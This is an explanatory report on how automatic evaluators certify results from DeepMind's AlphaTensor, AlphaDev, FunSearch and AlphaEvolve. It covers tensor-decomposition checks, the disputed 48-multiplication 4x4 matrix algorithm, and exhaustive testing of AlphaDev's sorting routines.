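# Automatic evaluators that certify AI discoveries: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

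## How an automatic evaluator can certify what no human found

An automatic evaluator is a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution to a problem is valid and scores how good it is. Between 2022 and 2025, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Google DeepMind since 2023), published four AI systems that depend on such programs: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Each found algorithms or mathematical objects better than any previously published. Mathematicians and engineers could verify these results by rerunning the check, without trusting the AI or understanding how it had arrived at them.

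### The loop

All four systems run the same loop. A generator proposes a *candidate*, which is an algorithm, program or construction. An *evaluator* checks the candidate and gives it a *score*. Good candidates influence what the generator proposes next, and the loop repeats thousands or millions of times.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea through a much older technique, local search. Suppose someone wants a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by edges) with 50 points and as many edges as possible, but with no triangles and no closed loops of four edges. Local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and scores the result by counting the edges and subtracting a penalty for any triangle or four-edge loop. It keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats until no small change helps.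 The generator is a random edit and the evaluator is a counting routine, and neither contains any graph theory.

Local search often gets stuck on a graph that no single edit improves, although much better graphs exist. The DeepMind systems replace random edits with proposals from a neural network that has learned something about which proposals are worth making. They do this in two different ways.

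### Two kinds of generator

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Both extend AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and treat the search for an algorithm as a single-player game. Each move adds a step to a candidate algorithm, and the reward depends on whether the candidate works and how efficiently it runs. A neural network suggests promising moves, a tree search explores where they lead, and the finished games become training data for the network.

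AlphaTensor was the first of these systems. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) trained it to output lists of small whole numbers. Each list encodes a method for multiplying two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) of a fixed size. For several sizes, AlphaTensor's methods need fewer multiplications than any earlier method.

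AlphaDev followed in June 2023. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev wrote short routines in assembly language, whose instructions translate directly into what a processor executes. Its routines for sorting three, four and five items went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of programming tools.

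The other two systems put a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, inside an evolutionary search. Each system keeps a pool of programs and their scores. It picks a few, favouring the high scorers, pastes them into a prompt and asks the model for a better one. The evaluator runs the new program and, if it is valid, adds it to the pool. Even when the goal is a mathematical object, the candidates are programs that build the object or search for it. Georgiev and colleagues argue that this helps because many "nice" objects have short descriptions in code, so a search among programs tends to avoid the countless messy objects that are merely hard to improve.

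FunSearch, from December 2023, evolves a single short Python function using Codey, a code-writing model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) showed the model two earlier functions at a time, in ascending order of score, and had it write a third. They never retrained the model, so the search's progress was kept only in its pool of functions. A *cap set* is a collection of grid points with no three in a line, and one of the functions builds a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known.

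AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, evolves whole files of code in any programming language, using Google's Gemini models as the generator. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its outputs include a scheduling rule for data centres, a simplified circuit, and a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with one multiplication fewer than the method known since 1969. Google has since opened the system to its cloud customers, as its engineer Tamulevičius announced.

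Here, "no human had produced it" means only that the result beats the published record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that an improvement on an established open problem is a clear sign that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. But it doesn't show that people couldn't have found the result. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, think human experts using more traditional methods could likely have matched some of its improvements. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months, while his team, who were not experts in many of those areas, needed a day or two for each. No evaluator computes novelty, so a person has to look up the record and might miss an obscure paper. This is presumably why Fawzi and colleagues attach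 "to our knowledge" to their claim of a first improvement in 50 years.

### Why checking can be easy when finding is hard

The simplest way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one goes in exactly. The first 168 primes fail, and the 169th, 1009, goes in 1013 times. Checking that 1009 × 1013 is correct takes a single multiplication, whether the answer came from trial division, a cleverer algorithm or a lucky guess.

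The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit products, which is trivial for a computer. To recover those primes from their product, trial division would have to test more than 10⁹⁶ primes first. Much better factoring methods exist, but according to *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), none is known that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length.

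A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether a program can also solve every such problem in polynomial time. It has been open since 1971 and was still unsettled in late November 2026, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026).

Most researchers expect that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues start from this view when they describe their targets as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". AlphaTensor's problem, finding the shortest recipe, also fits this description. It belongs to a family of problems that are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but checking a proposed recipe only requires multiplying it out, which is elementary.

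But checking is easy only for certain kinds of claim. A list of 512 points with no three in a line proves that an eight-dimensional cap set of that size exists, but not whether 513 points are possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that mathematicians know the true maximum only up to six dimensions. More generally, Cook reports that for the hardest NP problems, theorists do not expect every "no" answer to have a short proof. The searches in these four systems therefore aim for results that are valid and better than the record. Proving that a result is the best possible usually needs a different sort of argument.

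### What a pass means

Before any search starts, somebody has to write a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a valid and better candidate. For the graph problem, it would require 50 points with no triangles or four-edge loops, and count more edges as better. Novikov and colleagues divide the work in the same way, with the human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months discovering constraints that their first descriptions had left out.

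The evaluator implements the specification in code. Its *correctness check* decides whether a candidate is valid, and its score then ranks the valid ones by size, operation count, running time or another measure in the specification. Novikov and colleagues describe the usual pattern for a graph problem, in which the evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the required property and returns its size as the score.

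The local search above combines the two jobs by subtracting points for a triangle instead of rejecting the graph, which can reward graphs that break the rules. Suppose each edge adds one point and each triangle subtracts half a point. Then a new edge that closes one triangle (and no four-edge loop) raises the total by half a point, and the search will fill up with invalid graphs. Such a graph is a small *exploit*, a candidate that scores well because of an error or gap in the evaluator and not because it meets the goal. A separate correctness check would reject it regardless of its edge count.

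A correctness check is *sound* if it never passes an invalid candidate, though it may reject valid ones. For example, FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit, presumably including some that would have produced a good answer with more time or memory. The search may miss good answers this way, but discarding programs doesn't let a false result through.

Evaluators also differ in whether they prove a result or measure it. Multiplying 1009 by 1013 proves that they are factors of 1,022,117, and every machine that does arithmetic properly will get the same product. Timing that multiplication on a laptop gives a measurement, which depends on the laptop and on what else it was doing. Counts of edges, points or multiplications are exact, like the product, but running times vary, so Mankowitz and colleagues took theirs from 100 different machines and gave confidence intervals.

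Tests on sample inputs fall between the two. They prove that the candidate handled those inputs, but they give only evidence about the rest, unless the sample covers every case that matters. A *held-out test*, which uses inputs that played no part in the search, gives stronger evidence. FunSearch evolved its rules for packing items into bins on one set of problems, and the rules were then tested on a different set of standard benchmark problems.

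All of this runs inside a *harness*, the fixed code around the part that the search may change. The harness runs each candidate and records its score. A successful search produces a *certificate*, which is a finished candidate together with a check that anyone can rerun without trusting the system that found it. For example, the pair 1009 and 1013, plus the instruction to multiply them, is a certificate. Complexity theorists such as Cook use the word for the evidence alone, which here would be just the pair.

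### The oversight problem

The people who accepted these results faced a small, simple version of what this report calls the *oversight problem*, in which a judge must decide whether to accept the output of a more capable producer. The judge could not have produced this output, or not without months of work, and so has no answer of their own to compare it with.

Inspecting the generator doesn't help much either. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues say such models tend to confabulate, or produce plausible but false statements. AlphaTensor's network outputs moves and estimates of how the game will end, but no arguments for them.

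An evaluator makes judging easier because people only have to decide whether a program they wrote before the search began is correct, rather than whether a strange new candidate is. Novikov and colleagues describe this program as typically very simple for mathematical problems. If the program's correctness check is sound, the generator can be wrong nearly all the time and do no harm beyond wasted computing.

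Anyone judging a result still has to trust that the evaluator's code is correct and that the specification matches what people wanted. A search that submits millions of candidates is, in effect, also a thorough search for mistakes in that code.

The method also needs a check that somebody can write down. This requirement comes up when Cook imagines a practical fast algorithm for all NP problems. Such an algorithm would find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because a computer can easily recognise a formal proof, even one that no human can at first understand. For aircraft wings, physical theories or music, Cook thinks the benefit would depend on how far anyone can find an efficient procedure for recognising a good result. AlphaEvolve is limited in the same way, and Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside its scope.

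## Exact checking of an algebraic identity: AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor's evaluator is the easiest of the four to trust. It compares two blocks of whole numbers, and if they match, the candidate algorithm multiplies every pair of matrices correctly. The algebra behind this check is half a century older than AlphaTensor and is easiest to see in the first fast method for multiplying matrices.

### Strassen's seven products

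Suppose that A and B are 2 × 2 matrices and C is their product. The school method computes the top-left entry of C as a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The other three entries also take two products each, so the whole job takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, list all seven products, and four of them go into the top-left entry:

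- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Strassen's formula for that entry is c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. It looks nothing like a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, but multiplying out the brackets gives:

- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the correct value. For example, the a₁₁b₂₂ in the first line cancels the −a₁₁b₂₂ in the third. The other three entries of C work out the same way. The letters can stand for any numbers, so this short calculation covers every pair of 2 × 2 matrices.

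The letters can even stand for matrices. XY and YX are usually different for matrices, but the calculation never swaps the order of an a and a b. So a 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method then needs seven block products, each taking seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the school method's 64.

Specialists count multiplications and mostly ignore additions because these methods repeatedly split large matrices into blocks, and adding two large blocks takes far fewer steps than multiplying them. If a method multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, applying it recursively to N × N matrices takes a number of steps that grows like N to the power logₙ(R). That exponent is 3 for the school method and about 2.807 for Strassen's.

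Soon after Strassen's work, Shmuel Winograd proved that seven multiplications is the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known count is 23, and Novikov and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody knew whether fewer were possible.

### An algorithm as a sum of tensors

In this setting, a *tensor* is a three-dimensional block of numbers. The tensor Tₙ for multiplying n × n matrices has one axis for the entries of A, one for the entries of B and one for the entries of C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entry of A and its entry of B is one of the terms summed to give its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 2 matrices, the block has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them hold a 1, including those for (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁). For 4 × 4 matrices, it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096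 cells, of which 64 hold a 1. This block makes up most of AlphaTensor's specification and follows directly from the definition of matrix multiplication.

Each product in a method like Strassen's can be written as three lists of coefficients. The list u gives the coefficient of each entry of A in the left factor, v does the same for B in the right factor, and w gives the multiple of the product that is added to each entry of C. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the product m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) has u = (0, 0, 0, 1) and v = (−1, 0, 1, 0). Strassen adds m₄ to c₁₁ and c₂₁, so w = (1, 0, 1, 0).

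Multiplying every number in u by every number in v and every number in w fills a block of the same shape as the target. Mathematicians write this block u ⊗ v ⊗ w and call it a *rank-one tensor*. A method with R multiplications is correct if its R blocks add up to the target:

Tₙ = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + u⁽²⁾ ⊗ v⁽²⁾ ⊗ w⁽²⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ᴿ⁾

The *rank* of the tensor is the smallest number of terms in such a sum, so any correct list of R terms proves that the rank is at most R.

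Running the method with letters instead of numbers shows why equality is enough. The r-th multiplication uses the r-th lists to compute mᵣ = (the sum of all uᵢaᵢ) × (the sum of all vⱼbⱼ). The entry cₖ is the sum of all the mᵣ, each weighted by its own wₖ. After expanding the brackets, the coefficient of aᵢbⱼ in cₖ is the sum of uᵢvⱼwₖ over all R terms, which is the number in cell (i, j, k) of the summed blocks. If every cell matches the target, each entry of C contains the right products and no others, whatever the matrices are.

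Conversely, if cell (i, j, k) is wrong, the method computes a wrong cₖ when A has a single 1 in position i, B has a single 1 in position j, and all other entries are 0. So the check passes a list if and only if the list is valid. It is equivalent to running the method on all 256 pairs of such 4 × 4 matrices (16 choices for A times 16 for B), and a method of this form that is correct on those pairs is correct on every pair.

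To check a list of 47 terms, the evaluator computes 4,096 × 47 = 192,512 products of three small numbers and adds them up, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Finding a correct list is much harder. Fawzi and colleagues put the number of choices for a single term at more than 10¹² in most interesting cases, and the list needs dozens of terms that together satisfy the identity exactly.

### TensorGame

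In TensorGame, the game that AlphaTensor plays, finishing and passing the correctness check are the same event.

The game starts with the target tensor. On each move, the player picks three lists u, v and w and subtracts the block u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the current tensor. The remainder is called the *residual tensor*. If every entry of the residual is zero after R moves, the R subtracted blocks add up to the target, and by the argument above they form a correct algorithm with R multiplications.

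Each move represents one multiplication and earns a reward of −1, so the score of a finished game is minus the number of multiplications. A game that finishes in 47 moves scores −47, which is higher than the −49 for a game that finishes in 49.

A weak player might never finish, so Fawzi and colleagues limit the number of moves and penalize games that reach the limit unfinished. To calculate the penalty, the evaluator slices the residual into matrices and adds up their ranks. This total is an upper bound on the residual's rank, so that many more terms would be enough to finish. If the limit is 60 moves and the bound is 9, an unfinished game scores −69.

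This penalty is safer than the one in the previous section's graph example, where adding an edge could raise the score by more than the penalty for the triangles it created. Here, the player gains nothing by leaving a game unfinished, because there is always a complete decomposition that scores at least as well. Even a badly chosen penalty would only waste computing time, because nobody would mistake a non-zero residual for an algorithm.

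The last rule limits the coefficients. In ordinary arithmetic, the player may use only whole numbers from a short list, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Computers add and multiply small integers exactly, so the evaluator can always tell whether the residual is zero. If decimals were allowed, a cell might hold 0.0000001, and the evaluator would need a rule for how small a value counts as zero. Any such rule would be risky, because sums with too few terms can approximate some tensors as closely as anyone likes without ever equalling them, and a search for short sums would favour these approximations.

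The search uses only small integers as coefficients, so it can't find an algorithm that needs others, which Fawzi and colleagues name as a limitation. They partly get around it by running the game in about 100,000 coordinate systems, because small coefficients in one system can become larger ones in another. But they chose these systems so that integers always stay integers.

When AlphaTensor looks for a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, each move consists of 48 such digits, which allows about 280 trillion moves, compared with hundreds in chess and Go. The network samples promising moves instead of listing them all, and training took a week, with 1,600 machines playing games. It also learned from 5 million examples that were very easy to produce. Fawzi and colleagues multiplied out random lists of factors, and each list gave them a tensor with a known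 answer.

### What AlphaTensor found

Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor on matrices with up to five rows and columns. It matched the lowest known number of multiplications for every size and beat it for several. For example, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, down from the previous record of 80. Fawzi and colleagues also combined its methods recursively to improve the record for more than 70 larger sizes, up to 12 rows or columns. For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did no better than 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49. Mathematicians had previously known only one, which applies Strassen's method twice.

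The result that drew the most attention was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only modulo 2. In this arithmetic the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Each cell of the summed blocks therefore only has to be odd where the target has a 1 and even where the target has a 0.

A method can be correct modulo 2 but wrong for real numbers. Suppose the goal is to compute a₁b₁, and a candidate computes (a₁ + a₂)b₁ + a₂b₁, which expands to a₁b₁ + 2a₂b₁. Modulo 2, the second term vanishes and the candidate is correct. With real numbers, setting all three variables to 1 gives 3 instead of 1. A method that passes modulo 2 may contain any number of these extra doubled terms, and changing some signs might or might not remove them. By contrast, an equation that holds over the integers also holds modulo 2 and in every other number system, so AlphaTensor's 76-multiplication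 method works in all of them. A pass is therefore meaningful only if the specification states which arithmetic is used.

The proof also covers only the size that the system checked. AlphaTensor found efficient ways to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal) by a list of n numbers, for a few small values of n. Fawzi and colleagues spotted a pattern, wrote a general method that uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, and proved by hand that it works for every n, which the evaluator couldn't have done.

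AlphaTensor can also search for fast methods, in which case its evaluator measures running time as well as checking the identity exactly. For 4 × 4 block methods, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward at the end of the game equal to the negative of the measured running time, multiplied by a chosen weight. They timed each method on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, using either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or a Google TPU, a chip designed for machine learning. The best methods it found ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, although they had the same theoretical complexity and used more additions.

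These speed-ups are medians over 200 runs, and algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on the other. AlphaTensor receives the timing reward only after a candidate has reached the zero tensor, so a misleading measurement could lead the search to a slow algorithm but not an incorrect one. Rechecking the speed requires a V100, but rechecking the algebra does not.

### The 48-multiplication algorithm

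In ordinary arithmetic, the best known method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices used 49 multiplications until May 2025, when AlphaEvolve produced one that uses 48. The new method works for matrices of complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i² = −1.

AlphaTensor searched for decompositions by playing TensorGame, whereas AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs that do the searching. The first program used gradient descent. It starts with random coefficients, measures how far the summed blocks are from the target, and adjusts every coefficient to shrink the gap. This tends to produce numbers like 0.4998, which don't prove an exact identity. So Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, then check whether the sum equals the target exactly. Computers store halves without error, so this check is as reliable as it is for AlphaTensor's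 integers. Each program's score depended on the lowest rank it reached and on how often it got there from different random starts.

The instructions to the language model called for coefficients close to whole numbers, and the evolved program included a growing penalty for coefficients that weren't. The program also replaced coefficients at random, a step labelled "hallucination loss" in its comments, and added noise to its copy of the target tensor it was fitting. Such noise would make an evaluator unreliable, but here it was a harmless way to explore because the final comparison doesn't use the program's own measure of success.

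The argument was about whether the method was new, and nobody has disputed that it is correct. Novikov and colleagues wrote that finding a method of rank below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years in any number system of characteristic 0, such as the rational, real or complex numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) told the public that Strassen's algorithm was "previously known as the best in this setting".

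A week later, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra software Maple, pointed out that Winograd had published a way to do it with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. His trick starts from this product:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

If the order of multiplication doesn't matter, b₂a₂ is the same as a₂b₂. Subtracting a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ then leaves a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which is half of an entry in a 4 × 4 product. Each subtracted term involves only one row of A or one column of B, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. The full product takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the 16 entries, or 48 in total. The post adds that Waksman got down to 46 in 1970, if division by 2 is allowed, and that Rosowski later removed the need for division in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019).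 Complex numbers can be multiplied in any order, so there was already a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's method uses.

Novikov and colleagues had anticipated this in a footnote. They correctly noted that the older methods are not decompositions of the matrix multiplication tensor and do not work recursively. Winograd's brackets mix an a with a b, which the lists u and v cannot express. When the entries are blocks, b₂a₂ and a₂b₂ are different matrices, so the method fails. Without recursion, Winograd's method needs n³/2 + n² multiplications for n × n matrices (when n is even), which saves up to half of them but leaves the exponent at 3. AlphaEvolve's method lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.8074 to 2.7925. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of recursion would save about 12 per cent of the multiplications compared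 with Strassen's method.

The Maple post accepts all this and mainly criticizes the wording. The criticism seems fair, because the claim is about *rank*, a term that specialists understand but most other readers overlook.

A more serious problem for the claim is a journal article by Igor Kaporin that few people had noticed. It is dated November 2024, which on the published record puts Kaporin first by about six months. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Kaporin had announced a similar result there. Moran and colleagues describe his result as a complex algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications and analyse it as a tensor decomposition, so the reply about recursion does not apply to it.

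AlphaEvolve's algorithm is different from Kaporin's, though both use the same number of multiplications. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates gives Kaporin's algorithm only real coefficients, whereas AlphaEvolve's does have such a version. The evaluator does not check whether an algorithm is new, so only the literature could settle who came first.

### Removing the complex numbers

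Complex coefficients make a method slower, since one complex multiplication takes several real ones. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex coefficients within weeks by using a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, replacing A by U⁻¹AV and B by V⁻¹BW changes the product to U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Multiplying by U on the left and W⁻¹ on the right then recovers AB. Applying an algorithm to the replaced matrices therefore gives a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications and different coefficients.

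Dumas and colleagues first used this symmetry to put unnecessary complex numbers into Strassen's method. Then they looked for a transformation that would remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's. Its 48 terms fall into two families, of 16 and 32 terms, and a group of symmetries generates each family from a single term. So they only had to find matrices that made those two terms and four of the symmetries rational, which they did. The resulting method uses fractions but no complex numbers, and it works wherever division by 2 is possible. The article's PDF contains the program and a command to verify it in Maple.

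Moran and colleagues proved that AlphaEvolve's complex schemes have no equivalent with integer coefficients, which makes this algorithm's fractions unavoidable. AlphaTensor's search in ordinary arithmetic produced only integer coefficients, so it could not have found this algorithm however long it ran.

The identity check also covers only a method's correctness and its number of terms. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counted 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method before any simplification, against 318 for Strassen's method applied twice. Dumas and colleagues reduced the extra operations in their rational version to 315, although the post reduces Strassen's additions to 132. Two methods that are identical in exact arithmetic can also lose different amounts of precision to rounding on a real machine. In 2026, Dumas and the same two colleagues published *A more accurate rational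 non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*.

This is how the main results for 4 × 4 matrices compare:

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Everywhere | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Entries must commute | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Entries must commute; division by 2 | No |
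| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 only | Yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible | Yes |

In November 2026 the record for recursive methods outside modulo-2 arithmetic was still 48 multiplications, according to *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in the catalogue that Sedoglavic maintains at the University of Lille. The entry credits the original algorithm to AlphaEvolve and doesn't mention Kaporin. *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also credits AlphaEvolve with reaching 48 first. It lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem, and Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum.

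Epoch AI's published solution format allows complex coefficients, but solvers must define them exactly, as roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients. To use i, for example, they would supply t² + 1. The checker accepts integers and fractions but rejects all decimals, so solvers must write 0.5 as 1/2.

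## Exhaustive testing and speed measurement: AlphaDev

AlphaDev evaluates assembly programs by running them on test inputs. For routines that sort three, four or five numbers, a short list of tests can cover every possible input. Speed is harder to establish, and most later criticism of AlphaDev concerns the speed of its programs or the claim that it found the shortest one.

### AssemblyGame

A processor works on numbers in *registers*, a small set of storage slots, and keeps everything else in memory. AlphaDev's sorting programs use three main kinds of instruction. A *move* copies a number from one place to another. A *compare* records which of two numbers is larger. A *conditional move* copies a number only if the last comparison had a certain result.

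Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev's single-player game AssemblyGame. The player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. After each turn, the evaluator runs the unfinished program on a fixed set of test sequences and compares the outputs with the correctly sorted sequences. The player then sees what the registers and memory contain. The speed part of the reward is based on either the program's length or its measured running time (latency). The game ends after a limited number of turns, and an incorrect program loses regardless of its speed.

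A single wrong instruction can make a whole program fail, so the game is hard to explore. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore removed illegal or pointless moves, such as reading an empty register or making two comparisons in a row. These rules narrow the search without changing the correctness check.

### Why 13 tests can cover every input

If a program only moves and compares numbers, and it sorts 2, 1, 3 correctly, then it also sorts 40, −7, 1000, because these numbers are in the same relative order. The first comparison has the same result for both inputs, so the next conditional move does the same thing. Each register then holds a number from the same starting position in both runs, so the second comparison also has the same result, and so on to the end. The program therefore rearranges both inputs in the same way.

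Only the order pattern of the inputs matters, and three different numbers have six patterns. Ties add seven more. Any of the three pairs can be equal, with the remaining number above or below it, which makes six, and all three numbers can be equal. The total is 13, and the same kind of count gives 75 for four numbers and 541 for five. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues describe running each candidate on all of these patterns. Passing therefore proves that a candidate sorts correctly, and anyone can rerun the test in a moment.

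Testing a sorting program only on inputs without ties can miss errors. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, describe a rival search that tests only different numbers, which means six inputs for sort 3. They argue that this is enough because their programs contain no constants and only compare the input numbers with one another, and because equal numbers can go in either order. But their instructions include conditional moves for "less than" and "greater than" and none that also covers equality. A program built from them could try to put the smaller of a and b in an output register by copying a there if a < b and b there if a > b. If the two are equal, neither copy happens and the register keeps its previous value. This program passes every test with different numbers but can lose a number when there is a tie. Their printed 11-instruction example does handle ties correctly,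 but the six tests don't guarantee it.

The proof also assumes that the program compares numbers in the intended order. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, July 2023) presented a sort 3 program with 15 instructions, but Neri later added a correction saying that it works only for non-negative numbers. The program uses the processor's unsigned comparison, which treats −1 as 4,294,967,295. Such a program still passes all 13 patterns if the tests use only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Decimal types have a similar gap, because the special value "not a number" is not less than, equal to or greater than anything, so it fits none of the patterns. C++ avoids this problem by not requiring its sort to handle such values.

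Tests of the output can also miss side effects. The 28-instruction sort 4 program in the supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper overwrites the register r10d, but the surrounding C++ code doesn't declare this to the compiler, which might be storing another value in that register. Neither Neri nor Ullrich and Hack reported an input that AlphaDev's sort 3 program sorts incorrectly when they ran it against their own programs.

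### A shortcut that needed repair

The number of patterns grows from 4,683 for six numbers to 545,835 for eight. Fewer tests are needed for a *sorting network*, a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. If a network sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list of numbers, so 256 tests are enough for eight numbers.

This rule, the zero-one principle, fails for AlphaDev's programs because they can compare one pair of numbers and then move a different pair. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, it outputs 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2.

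They repaired the shortcut by restricting the conditional moves. Whenever the two compared numbers are equal on a list of 0s and 1s, the number to be copied and the number it would replace must also have that value. They proved that testing lists of 0s and 1s is then enough, although the restriction might exclude some good programs. With this check and several changes to the search, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8.

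Other kinds of program can be checked with even fewer tests. djbsort (2026), a sorting library, includes a tool that checks programs meant to merge two sorted sequences. If such a program uses only minimum and maximum operations, passing four tests proves that it can merge any three sorted numbers with any five, even though eight different numbers can interleave in 56 ways.

### The swap move

The usual sorting network for three numbers has three steps. In assembly, each step takes four instructions: a move to save a copy, a compare and two conditional moves. Reading the three numbers from memory and writing them back takes six more, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a program with 17.

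Call the numbers A, B and C. The first step sorts the last two, so that B ≤ C. The other two steps then produce these outputs:

- first: min(A, B, C)
- second: max(min(A, C), B)
- third: max(A, C)

Since B ≤ C, the first output is min(A, B). Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "AlphaDev swap move". If A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, the shortened formulas give 1, 2, 3. But they fail if B and C are in the wrong order. For example, if A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, they give 2, 2, 3.

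Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, identified the instruction that this saves, which "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing". Just before the last comparison, one register holds A and another holds min(A, C). The standard program copies min(A, C) over A in case it is the smallest number, and keeps the copy only if min(A, C) is less than B. Because B ≤ C, min(A, C) must then be A, which the register already held.

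The 13 tests had already proved that the shorter program was correct. The explanation is still useful because it lets people apply the trick elsewhere. The swap move helped AlphaDev shorten sort 5 from 46 instructions to 42, but its sort 4 program has 28 instructions, the same as the human benchmark. In sort 8, AlphaDev found a similar saving that works because an earlier step guarantees D ≥ min(A, C).

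### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no sort 3 program has fewer than 17 instructions. The search had to cover roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with pruning. They called this approach infeasible for sort 4 and above.

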